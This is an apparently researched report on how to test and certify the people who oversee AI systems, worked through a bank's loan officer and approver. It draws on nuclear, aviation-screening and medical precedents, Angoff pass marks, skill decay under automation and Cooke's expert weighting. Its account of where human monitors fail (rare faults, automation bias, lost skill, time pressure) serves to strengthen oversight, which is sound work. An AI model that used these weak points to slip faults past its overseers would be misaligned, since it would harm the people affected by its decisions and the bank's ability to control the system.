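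False alarms help to show whether coaching has taught people to find faults, which should raise *d′*, or has only made them suspicious, which should lower *c* and leave *d′* about the same. The bank can tell candidates which kinds of fault matter, but should keep the actual files secret and replace them regularly. Verí suggests scenarios in which one fact changes midway. For instance, an applicant might lose her job after the system has scored her, and the officer couldn't rely on a memorised routine to decide what to do next.

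A test can also be unrealistic because it contains too many errors. Candidates stay alert when a quarter of the outputs are faulty, but few people could stay that alert if only 2% were. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

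One remedy is for the bank to plant cases in the officer's ordinary queue, long after the last fault she saw. She should know that the bank does this but not when, and the bank must make sure that no planted case can affect a real applicant. Planting too many would defeat the purpose, because she would come to expect them again.

Planted faults may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. In the coding experiment, the share of people who fixed a hidden fault ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the fault, a difference that the researchers' pilot had not revealed. A candidate's score could therefore depend heavily on which faults she got. The bank should copy faults from real incidents where possible, try them out on experienced staff, and use several examples of each kind. People who know the job should also review the cases. AI specialists wrote the Navy scenarios without naval experts,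 and Bogart and colleagues wonder whether more naval input would have made the test closer to the real tasks.

Designers can't plant faults they haven't thought of, so it is harder to test whether an overseer would catch them. An officer might find every misread salary but miss a new kind of error that appears after the supplier changes the system. The bank can ask someone outside the design team to add faults they choose, and keep one or two kinds of fault out of all training. This tests whether the officer can find a fault that nobody has described to her, although someone still had to imagine it.

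Some kinds of fault that the test doesn't include will show up only in real work, which is another reason for a second person to recheck some of the officer's decisions at random. It helps if the second reviewer works differently from the first. In Litvak's experiment, the AI systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone, because they missed different errors. The next version of the test can include any new kinds of fault that the rechecks uncover.

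## How to set a pass mark and keep the approval current

After scoring the loan officer's test, the bank must decide what score is good enough and how long the result should count. With only ten planted errors, a pass mark of 80% lets through many people who typically miss three faults in every ten. Even a well-earned pass loses value if the officer then spends two years agreeing with the system.

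### Why ten planted errors are too few

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of catching each planted error, independently of the others. To reach a mark of eight out of ten, she must catch eight, nine or all ten. The chance of that is:

45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² + 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

There are 45 ways to miss two errors out of ten and 10 ways to miss one. The same calculation for other candidates, and for a test four times as long, gives these chances of passing:

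| True catch rate | 10 errors, mark of 8 | 40 errors, mark of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 80% | 68% | 59% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% |

The pass mark is 80% in both tests, but weak candidates are much less likely to pass the longer one by luck. If half the candidates catch 70% of errors and half catch 90%, about 29% of those who pass the short test are from the weaker group, compared with 10% for the long test. Retakes make the short test even less reliable. With three attempts on fresh files, a candidate who catches 70% of errors has a 76% chance of passing the short test at least once, compared with 30% for the long test.

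Neither test is much use for judging an officer whose true rate is exactly 80%, but that matters less because wrongly passing or failing a borderline officer is a small mistake.

However, a test with forty errors takes time. If a quarter of the files are faulty, the officer has to read 160 files, which takes eight hours at three minutes each. The bank can spread the test over several days. It should also vary the errors, since forty misread salaries would mostly test whether the officer checks salaries. The bank also needs a separate limit on false alarms.

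### Choosing the mark

A licensing examination should identify people with the minimum knowledge and experience to work safely, according to *Licensure Examinations*, guidance from CLEAR, an association of professional regulators. It isn't meant to find the best candidates. The bank therefore needs to know what score a barely acceptable overseer would get.

The Angoff method, named after the American testing specialist William Angoff, is a common way to estimate this. Methods of this kind are the subject of NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching unit from a professional body for educational testing. In the Angoff method, a panel of experts pictures a barely acceptable candidate and estimates that person's chance of getting each item right. The average estimates, added up, give the pass mark. For a test with forty planted errors, the bank's panel might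 produce these figures:

| Kind of error | Number planted | Estimated catch rate | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly salary read as annual | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Debt counted twice | 10 | 85% | 8.5 |
| Record of someone with the same name | 10 | 75% | 7.5 |
| Debt missing from the summary | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Total | 40 | | 31.5 |

The bank would round this up to 32. HumRRO (2019), a handout from an American personnel-testing research organisation, recommends very experienced job holders as judges, provided they also know colleagues who perform near the minimum. The judges discuss their estimates and look at data on the likely effect of the mark, then each make a final judgment independently. An analyst calculates the resulting mark and recommends it to whoever sets policy.

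The panel's estimates can still be wrong. An expert who has already seen the answer may forget how hard a fault is to spot. *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactor operators in the United States, warns NRC examiners about this bias. The panel can check its estimates by trying the test on experienced staff and on beginners.

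The costs of the two possible mistakes should then move the mark up or down. Suppose again that half the candidates catch 70% of errors and half catch 90%, and that the bank considers only the 90% group fit for the role:

| Mark out of 40 | Weak candidates who pass | Strong candidates who fail | Best if a wrong pass costs this many times as much as a wrong fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.1% | 1.5% | 0.1 to 0.5 |
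| 33 | 5.5% | 4.2% | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| 34 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 1.8 to 7 |
| 35 | 0.9% | 20.6% | 7 to 27 |

For example, raising the mark from 33 to 34 wrongly fails another 5.8% of strong candidates but stops another 3.1% of weak ones. The higher mark is worthwhile if passing a weak candidate does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as failing a strong one. A bank that can retrain and retest a failed officer cheaply should probably choose 34 or 35, since an unfit overseer might let through wrongful refusals for months. The figures in the last column also depend on the mix of candidates, and become nine times as large if there are nine strong candidates for every weak one.

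The NRC instead fixes the pass mark at 80% and expects examiners to adjust the difficulty, aiming for questions that 70% to 90% of candidates answer correctly. So an 80% mark copied from another test has no particular meaning. The officer's online course also required 80%, but its questions had nothing to do with credit scoring.

### Reactor operators

Reactor operators must pass a written examination and an operating test before they get a licence. The written part lasts up to six hours, or nine for someone who also takes the senior operator's questions. In the operating test, a new operator carries out 15 tasks, some of which require an alternative method because something has gone wrong. The operator then works in a team through two or three simulated events, each lasting an hour or more. A high score in one part can't make up for failing another.

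Several of the NRC's rules would suit a test of AI overseers. If a candidate asks the examiner to double-check an action, the examiner acknowledges the request without revealing whether the action is right. A candidate who starts to make a mistake remains responsible for it even if a teammate corrects it. If a candidate notices a teammate's wrong decision but doesn't correct it, the examiner may conclude that the candidate agrees with it. An examiner should be able to conclude the same about an overseer who notices a wrong output and doesn't correct it.

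*Subpart F—Licenses*, in the federal regulations in force in August 2026 (eCFR), requires licensed operators to take an operating test every year and a written examination as part of a requalification programme that lasts no more than two years. The licence expires after six years. To stay active, an operator at a power plant must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job.

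An operator who fails requalification should leave licensed duties, get more training and pass a new test before returning. The employer normally runs these tests under an NRC-approved programme, but the NRC can run them itself. When it does, it judges the whole programme unsatisfactory if fewer than 75% of a sample of at least 12 operators pass. A similar rule would give a bank a reason to train its overseers properly instead of blaming each one who fails.

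The argument that scores predict performance relies mainly on a study of the job. An industry body identified nearly 800 tasks and more than 28,000 items of knowledge and ability. The NRC drew a set of statements from this work, and experts rated how important each one was to safety. This is good evidence that the examination covers the right material, but it doesn't show that operators with higher scores run a reactor more safely. That would be hard to establish because low scorers never get the job and serious accidents are rare.

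The whole arrangement is also expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes ten candidates who took the senior operator examinations for a plant in Georgia in 2011. They came from a class of twenty that had begun preparing nearly two years earlier. Few banks could justify that much preparation for one overseer, but they could copy the annual practical test and the supervised return.

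### Airport baggage screeners

Airport screeners also take formal tests, such as QinetiQ's *National X-ray Competency Test*, in which they have to recognise prohibited and everyday items and complete a separate knowledge section. The images change every year, and airports use the test both after initial training and for staff already at work.

Screeners also face tests while they work. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and records whether the screener reports it. The idea predates airport security. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who remarked in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to improve the work of radar operators and factory inspectors.

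In the United States, a screener who fails an operational test must complete remedial training before returning to that task. EU rules require X-ray screeners to recertify at least every three years, with an image test and a review of their performance at work. Those who don't succeed within a reasonable time, normally three months, lose their authorisation.

A test given during real work may not predict real performance. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from the University of Basel, describes the reliability and validity of projection data as poorly researched and unconfirmed. One difficulty is that the projected picture may not look like a real threat. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned to check this for the US aviation authority by comparing screeners' performance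 on fictional and real threat images.

Some images are also much harder than others. A knife seen edge-on in a crowded suitcase is harder to recognise than one lying flat in a nearly empty bag. Two screeners can get different scores because they saw different images, so an airport has to pool results from many images before comparing screeners. A bank that plants one fault a month in each officer's queue would have the same problem.

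### Breast-screening readers

Unlike the other two precedents, breast screening has a way to learn later about some of the errors that people missed. The specialists who read mammograms for the British programme take part in the PERFORMS scheme, usually reading two sets of 60 difficult cases a year. The organisers know which cases contain cancer, so they can measure both missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. They also compare each reader's answers with those of other readers.

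The programme also audits real work. It records how many cancers each reader finds, how many women the reader recalls, and which cancers appear between one screening and the next. Reviewers recheck the earlier images to see whether those cancers were visible. A poor result on a test set usually leads to feedback, more training and a closer look at the reader's real results rather than immediate removal.

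Researchers have compared test-set scores with clinical performance more directly for screening readers than for the other two professions. They have generally found a positive but modest relationship, and sometimes hardly any. Test sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and readers know that no patient depends on their answers. Clinical results are also a noisy standard, because even a busy reader sees few cancers in a year. It is reasonable to use a test-set score to decide whose work needs a closer look.

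A bank could copy the audit by tracing bad loans, complaints, and refusals that a second officer later reversed. This would miss many wrongly refused applicants who went elsewhere, so the bank should also have someone reassess a random sample of refused applications without seeing the score.

### Why rare faults are easier to miss

People in all three professions search for something that is seldom there, which makes it easier to miss. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

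Much of this effect seems to come from a change in how readily people object, instead of a loss of ability to see the target. Reviewer A in the earlier example had a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.96 and a decision criterion (*c*) of 0.23, which corresponds to catching 77% of faults. Suppose that at work, where only 2% of outputs are faulty, the criterion rises by 0.5 to 0.73. The hit rate then becomes:

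*H* = Φ(1.96/2 − 0.73) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%

Here Φ turns a position on a standard bell curve back into a share. A would miss 40% of the faults at work, compared with 23% in the test, despite being just as skilled. The size of the shift is an assumption, and the bank would have to measure it on its own staff. But the bank should not assume that a 77% hit rate in a test means 77% at work.

### How skill fades when a machine does the checking

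Skill can also decline. In the study of endoscopists mentioned earlier, the share of examinations without AI in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) cite this study as the closest evidence on their subject, but note that changes in effort or patient mix could explain some of the fall.

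They also cite research on 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total experience did. So the number of files the loan officer has decided on her own this year may be a better guide to her skill than her twelve years in lending.

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation whose reviewers work with an automated checker. At the bank, this could be a second program that marks doubtful credit scores for the officer's attention. In the model, skill fades without practice, and the organisation pays for as much practice as it finds worthwhile. A better checker makes each extra unit of human skill less useful while the checker is working, so the organisation may keep less of it:

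| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These results are simulated and depend on the settings the researchers chose. People recover as they practise again, so after ten periods without the checker the gap between the best and weakest cases falls to about six percentage points. The model shows why good results with the checker running are poor evidence that people could manage without it. It doesn't show that buying a better checker is a mistake, because the organisation with the best checker still has lower total costs on average.

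*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, draws a similar conclusion and calls for regular practice without the AI system, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". The comparison somewhat overstates aviation's record. According to Gan and Gan, the US regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually, but government auditors found three years later that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

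### Leaving a margin for decline

A pass mark can allow for some loss of skill. Gan and Gan give a simple rule for this, which uses the square of *d′* because the squares add up when sources of evidence are independent. Skill here means the part of *d′*² that exceeds what an untrained person would score. If a share *q* of it survives each period, and new training takes *L* periods to have any effect, then the skill needed at the start is:

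starting skill = required skill / *q*^(*L* − 1)

Suppose the bank wants the officer to catch at least 80% of faults without the checker while flagging no more than 10% of sound outputs. That requires a *d′* of 2.12, or a *d′*² of 4.51. An untrained person might score 0.25, which leaves 4.26 as the required skill. If she loses 10% of it each quarter and retraining takes four quarters to help, she needs to start with:

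4.26 / 0.9³ ≈ 5.84

Adding back the 0.25 gives a *d′* of about 2.47. At the same false-alarm rate, she would have to catch 88% of faults on the day of the test to still catch 80% three quarters later. The 10% loss is illustrative, since nobody has yet measured how quickly AI overseers lose this kind of skill. If she keeps practising, or if the bank can quickly bring in someone else, the margin can be smaller. The bank could also ask her to object more readily while the checker is down, and accept the extra false alarms.

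### Tracking the decline with unannounced cases

The bank can find out how fast its own officers lose skill by comparing their results over time on the unannounced cases it plants in their ordinary work. It should switch off the automated checker for some of these cases, because an officer who catches a fault only when the checker marks it hasn't shown that she could find it alone.

Tracking an officer's performance takes many planted cases. If the bank plants one fault a week and an officer catches about 80% of them, her yearly rate has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Her rate would have to fall by about 16 points from one year to the next before the bank could be reasonably confident that the change wasn't luck. Pooling the results of ten officers reduces the drop needed to about five points. Planted cases can therefore reveal a general decline fairly early, but for one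 officer they are better at detecting a large, sudden drop than a gradual one.

Gan and Gan reach a similar conclusion about formal tests. In their example, *d′* has a standard error of about 0.25 even with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases. Adding 300 sound cases reduces the error to 0.16, because when false alarms are few, most of the imprecision comes from the sound cases.

The same results can reveal automation bias. Suppose the officer has a *d′* of 1.6 alone and the checker has 2.5 alone. If they notice different things and she makes full use of both, together they should reach:

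√(1.6² + 2.5²) ≈ 2.97

If they reach only 2.5, her review adds nothing. She may be deferring to the checker, or both may be catching the same faults. The calculation works only if the checker gives her a graded score, since a pass or fail leaves out some of its evidence. Retesting the checker on recent cases also helps, because its accuracy can drop without anyone noticing.

### When to renew an approval

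Langer and colleagues left open how often to test overseers, and the three precedents don't settle it, since their intervals range from continual testing to three years. A bank could reasonably start with an annual test and use planted cases in between. If overseers' performance on those cases declines rapidly, the bank should test more often.

An approval should also name the system it covers. A reactor operator's licence is valid for one facility and only for the controls it specifies, according to the eCFR. A loan officer's approval could cover one version of the scoring system and certain kinds of loan. When the supplier changes the model or the screen, the bank should find out what new faults are likely and test the officer on them. A small visual change might need only a few test cases, but the bank should require a new test if the system begins to take actions by itself.

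Gan and Gan suggest adopting three parts of the reactor rules, which the bank could apply as follows:

- The officer decides a minimum number of files each month without seeing the score or the checker's marks.
- She regularly takes a test without those aids, on cases whose right answers the bank has established.
- If she falls below the minimum practice, or returns from a long absence, she works under supervision before overseeing the system alone again.

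They would require enough practice to maintain an officer's catch rate, rather than a fixed number of hours. This seems right, because an officer who races through fifty files without learning whether her decisions were correct has had little useful practice.

### Time, authority and incentives

An officer can pass all these tests and still do the job badly because of problems that a higher pass mark would not solve. If a proper check takes six minutes and she has 120 files to review in seven and a half hours, she can check only 75 of them properly. Her manager may routinely reverse her objections, or her bonus may depend on speed.

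In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, written while the AI Act was still a draft, Laux (2023) divides the reasons overseers fail into lack of competence and wrong incentives. He counts too little time to form an independent judgment, tiredness, boredom and financial self-interest as incentive problems. He also distinguishes people who can influence a decision as it is made from those who review it afterwards. Outside auditors belong to the second group, and they may be lenient with a company that could hire them again.

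The bank can use its own tests to tell these causes apart. Suppose the officer catches 36 of 40 planted errors in the test but only 24 of 40 similar ones in her ordinary queue. Neither luck nor a lack of skill is likely to explain a difference that large. The rarity of faults may account for part of it. The bank could halve her queue for a month and see whether her catch rate recovers.

Laux's answer is to assume that overseers will sometimes fail and to design institutions around that. He adapts six principles from democratic theory:

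- **Justification:** an organisation explains why it uses the system and tests whether its human oversight works.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't become too close to the company they review.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide, so that one person's bias or self-interest counts for less.
- **Limited powers:** no single oversight body has all the authority, and reviewers can check one another.
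- **Accountability:** people affected can complain or appeal, and negligent overseers may be liable.
- **Transparency:** the public can find out how the oversight works and how well the overseers perform.

Laux wrote these principles mainly for public bodies, did not test them, and expects them to conflict at times. For example, rotation makes auditors more independent but gives them less time to learn a system. He is more confident that the principles will improve incentives than competence.

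Some advice on human oversight needs adjusting for a bank. Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain from combining their judgments, and would add a third. That is a good point about voting, but a bank can let either of two officers stop a decision. If each officer catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, and their errors are unrelated, together they catch 96% of faults and flag 19% of sound outputs. In practice they may miss the same faults, and each may be less careful because the other is checking.

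Liability can also backfire, because an officer who is punished for every missed fault but never for a false alarm has good reason to flag almost everything. The bank should review both kinds of mistake and should not hold her responsible for files she had no time to read.

None of the six principles directly gives an overseer more time or authority, but an honest justification would have to cover both. The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, and the bank can check whether its officer has them by recording what happens after she objects to a planted error. If a manager overturns a correct objection, or the system sends its decision before anyone reads it, retraining the officer will not help.

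## How to assess the people who approve deployments

The head of credit risk, who approved the bank's scoring system, also needs testing, but he is harder to test than the loan officer. The bank can test her by planting faults among the dozens of files she decides each day, whereas he may approve four systems a year, and the bank may wait years to learn whether he was right.

### Why an approver's record is hard to read

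Suppose that 5% of the systems a careful approver lets through cause serious harm within three years, compared with 15% for a careless approver. If each approves 12 systems, the chance that none causes serious harm is 0.95¹² ≈ 54% for the careful approver and 0.85¹² ≈ 14% for the careless one. Nearly half of careful approvers will therefore have at least one failure, and about one in seven careless approvers will have none. At four approvals a year, the bank would need six years to collect even this much evidence, because the approvals take three years and the last system must then be observed for another three.

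A good decision can also turn out badly. If a system saves the bank €400,000 a year and has a 2% chance of causing a €5 million loss, the expected loss is €100,000, so approving it makes financial sense even if the loss later happens. Someone who approved the same system without opening the test report would usually look just as competent. The bank never learns how a refused system would have performed, so an approver who refuses everything has no failures on record.

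Sometimes the approver never sees an important warning. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, uses the term "qualification attrition" for the loss of assumptions, doubts and dissent as an analysis passes from one person or AI system to the next. At the bank, an analyst might write that the supplier tested the scoring system almost entirely on salaried applicants. An AI summary shortens this to "tested mainly on salaried applicants", which becomes "tested on 40,000 applicants" in a manager's briefing. Each step looks reasonable, but the head of credit risk approves the system for self-employed people too. Hill's argument is theoretical, and he gives no data on how often this happens. He notes that important doubts can survive in a short briefing and get lost in a long report.

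An approver may miss a system's weaknesses because of the briefings he is given. The bank can check this by giving him the briefing for one system and the full report for another system with a similar weakness. If he finds the weakness only in the full report, the bank should start by fixing its briefings. One pair of cases proves little, but repeating the comparison with several approvers would be informative.

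### Self-rated understanding of AI risk

No published study appears to have directly tested whether decision-makers who rate their understanding of AI risk highly make better decisions about deploying AI. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers and can openers.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known of these in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of those things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Across several versions of the experiment, ratings fell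 after people had tried to explain. Later researchers used two of the original studies to estimate the drop at about half a standard deviation. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. The head of credit risk may feel that he understands the system because he knows that the score separates good borrowers from bad ones, yet be unable to say why it makes more mistakes with self-employed people. Expertise may not protect him from this error. Gaviria and Corredor cite research by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but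 not everyday topics. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people may mistake what they can look up for what they know. That prediction is plausible for an approver who reads AI summaries.

The bank would learn more by marking each approver's explanation of the system than by trusting the lower self-rating the approver gives afterwards. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the five devices that people had not explained. Because ratings often drop when researchers simply ask twice, two further experiments included people who explained nothing, and explaining one thing still lowered ratings of others. Failing to explain something seems to make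 people humbler in general, so the new rating doesn't show which parts of the system the approver fails to understand.

### The Personal Understanding Statement

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a document that combines an approver's claims about their understanding with tests of it. The proposal starts from the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Now that AI can produce a coherent one, and companies are in a hurry to deploy, a company may have a safety case that nobody understands.

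The approver's document, called a Personal Understanding Statement, makes one main claim: "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB." UB stands for the Understanding Basis, a version of the safety case with added analysis of whether its evidence and simplifications are good enough for the decision. The main claim depends on understanding four things:

- the safety justification, which is the argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy;
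- the system in its context, including the people and processes around it;
- the decision itself, including what it is for and what follows if it is wrong;
- the choice of that decision over the alternatives.

An approver can understand the first three perfectly and still fail on the last by answering the wrong question well. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat the last as a condition for the rest.

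For each of the four, the approver should be able to *reason* from the evidence to the claims, *explain* the matter in their own words, *predict* what would happen if something changed, *challenge* weak points, and *revise* the case or the decision when the evidence requires it. No approver can do all this alone for a complex system, so the statement distinguishes direct grasp from warranted deference. Approvers have direct grasp of a part of the case if they can reconstruct and defend it themselves. If they can't, their deference is warranted if they know what the part contributes and give good reasons for trusting whoever produced it.

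A short statement for the head of credit risk might look like this, if he wants to approve the scoring system for personal loans up to €20,000 for one year:

| What he must understand | His claim | Grasp or deference | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety justification | The tests support our limit on wrongful refusals. | Defers to the bank's model validator on the statistics | *Reason:* he closes the file and rebuilds the argument. *Challenge:* he looks for errors planted in a copy of the test report. |
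| System in its context | I know what data the system receives and how loan officers use the score. | Direct grasp | *Predict:* the examiner doubles the share of self-employed applicants, and he says which results no longer hold. |
| Decision | I know what a wrong approval would cost. | Direct grasp | *Explain:* he explains the decision without notes to a branch manager, who then has to restate it. |
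| Choice of decision | Approval is better than a trial on small loans. | Direct grasp | *Revise:* he says what evidence would make him choose the trial. |

The statement also includes a register of what the approver doesn't understand. For each gap, the approver records how much they grasp and whether the decision depends on it:

| Gap | How much he grasps | Does the decision depend on it? | What he does |
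|---|---|---|---|
| How the supplier's learning algorithm works | Only its role | No, the measured errors are enough | Records the gap |
| How the supplier estimated errors for self-employed applicants | Part of it | Yes | Has the validator check it, or excludes these applicants |
| What another year of the old process would cost | Nothing | Yes | Finds out before deciding |

The register is a good idea because it makes an approver state what he is taking on trust. But both judgments in it are self-ratings, and the second can require knowledge the approver lacks. Suppose the algorithm learned from the bank's past decisions, and the supplier measured errors against those decisions. A system that copied an old prejudice would then seem accurate. The head of credit risk wrote that the measured errors were enough, but he would need to know more about the algorithm to see that he was wrong.

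The approver's record of the main claim, their levels of understanding and any unease is also a self-report. Barrett and colleagues want approvers to investigate unease because it may be a sign that someone has glossed over an awkward fact.

The sample tests produce results that another person can check. In one, the approver explains the system to a colleague without notes and then takes questions for 15 minutes, after which the colleague must be able to restate the hazards correctly. In another, an expert prepares six changes to the system, keeps them secret until the test, and compares the approver's predictions with the right answers. The approver may also have to defend the case without AI help, or respond to a plausible-sounding AI output that contains a logical flaw.

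Some details of these tests need work. In one, the approver must find and explain every error in a plausible analysis, without knowing whether there are two or three. Well-argued false alarms carry no penalty. With three errors, someone who typically finds 70% of such errors has a 34% chance of passing, and someone who finds 90% has a 27% chance of failing. As in the loan officer's test, the bank should include more errors and count false alarms. Approvers evaluate themselves on several other tests, which makes those tests self-reports, and the project team marks others by consensus. An approver's subordinates may be reluctant to fail him, so the bank should use an examiner who doesn't report to him and has no stake in the system.

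Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried the tests on decision-makers. They drafted statements for a fictional company, with four team members each covering one part. They report that writing the statements made people admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped to build the case. The member who covered the choice of decision listed no gaps. It is unknown whether people who pass such tests make better approval decisions.

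Deference can also pass through several people, and the statement alone can't establish whether each is right to trust the next. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on engineers. Barrett and colleagues don't settle what would justify trust along such a chain, and in practice people often rely on job titles and reputation.

### Experts' reputations and their accuracy

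In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested how well reputation predicts accuracy among 123 people working in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, participants briefly introduced themselves, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they and everyone else would do on questions about the workshop's subject. They answered five to ten factual questions in private, saw the group's answers, usually discussed them, and answered again.

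People largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with the average rating from colleagues, even though some participants had known each other for only about a minute. Most people rated themselves slightly lower than their colleagues did. Colleagues tended to give higher ratings to people with more years of experience.

Those ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between ratings and accuracy was not statistically significant in any workshop, before or after discussion, but each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect a modest relationship. The average of the six first-round correlations, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.19, with a conventional 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.37, so highly rated experts may have been slightly more accurate. With a correlation of 0.19, a bank that chose the better-regarded of two experts would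 get the more accurate one about 56% of the time.

Burgman and colleagues don't report how self-ratings correlated with accuracy. Self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with colleagues' ratings, which correlated at only 0.19 with accuracy. Self-ratings therefore probably predicted accuracy weakly too, but these two figures are mathematically consistent with any correlation from about −0.36 to 0.68.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study of 76 people who estimated facts about the Great Barrier Reef, also found no clear difference in accuracy by form of address (such as Dr or Mr), age or type of employer. It did find some evidence that people who had published at least one technical report or paper were better calibrated.

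In Burgman's workshops, discussion improved the average accuracy of every group. The average of a group's final answers was generally at least as good as the first answers of its most highly regarded member. For a difficult approval, the bank could ask several people for private estimates, let them discuss their reasons, and then ask again in private. The head of credit risk would still decide, but he would have more to rely on than the most senior person's opinion.

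### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Burgman and colleagues based their procedure partly on the work of Roger Cooke, whose 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty* set out a way to give better-performing experts more influence. The organiser first asks the experts questions whose answers they don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. For a credit-scoring approval, the organiser might ask what share of the previous system's refusals the loan officers overturned in its first six months.

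Experts answer each question with three numbers. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's numbers should divide the true answers into four groups containing 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of them. Cooke measures the distance from that pattern as:

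distance = 2*n* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *s* is the actual share of answers in each group, *p* is the expected share, and Σ means adding up the four groups. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would be at least this far off by luck, which comes from a standard table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). If an expert's ten answers divide 1, 4, 4 and 1, the distance is:

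20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89

That gives a calibration score of 0.83. The organiser also calculates an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off such as 0.05.

Three colleagues at the bank might score as follows. The last column is their answer to the question that matters, how likely it is that more than 3% of the new system's refusals will be wrongful:

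| | True answers in each group | Calibration | Information | Share of weight | Chance of more than 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 64% | 20% |
| Analyst | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 36% | 10% |
| Director | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.9 | 0% | 2% |

The weighted estimate is about 16%, compared with 11% if all three count equally. The director gave the narrowest ranges and probably sounded the most certain, but six of the ten true answers fell outside those ranges.

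Critics doubt that people who answer the known questions well will also answer the unknown one well. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that much of the evidence for the method came from the same questions that had set the weights. When he tested the weights on questions he had held back, he found no clear advantage over weighting everyone equally. Abigail Colson and Cooke repeated the test in 2017 with 33 newer studies, and the weighted estimates did better in 26 of them on a measure that combines calibration and information. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, since equal weighting was somewhat better calibrated. The method also tends to give most of the weight to one or two people. With only ten questions, someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth just 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of capturing nine or ten of the answers.

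Weighting doesn't apply when there is only one approver, but the bank can use the same test questions to check whether the ranges he gives are too narrow. It can also use them to choose whom he defers to, because having the best record on those questions is a better reason to defer to someone than seniority.

### Expert estimates that nobody can score yet

Few such records exist for the largest risks of AI. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments took no further measures.

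Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial publications, and they chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough to rate. The study shows what informed people believe and which actors they hold responsible, but not how accurate their estimates are. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts are not forecasters with a track record, that people worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% on average, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects disagreement among the experts and the size of the sample, so a mistake they all shared would not widen it.

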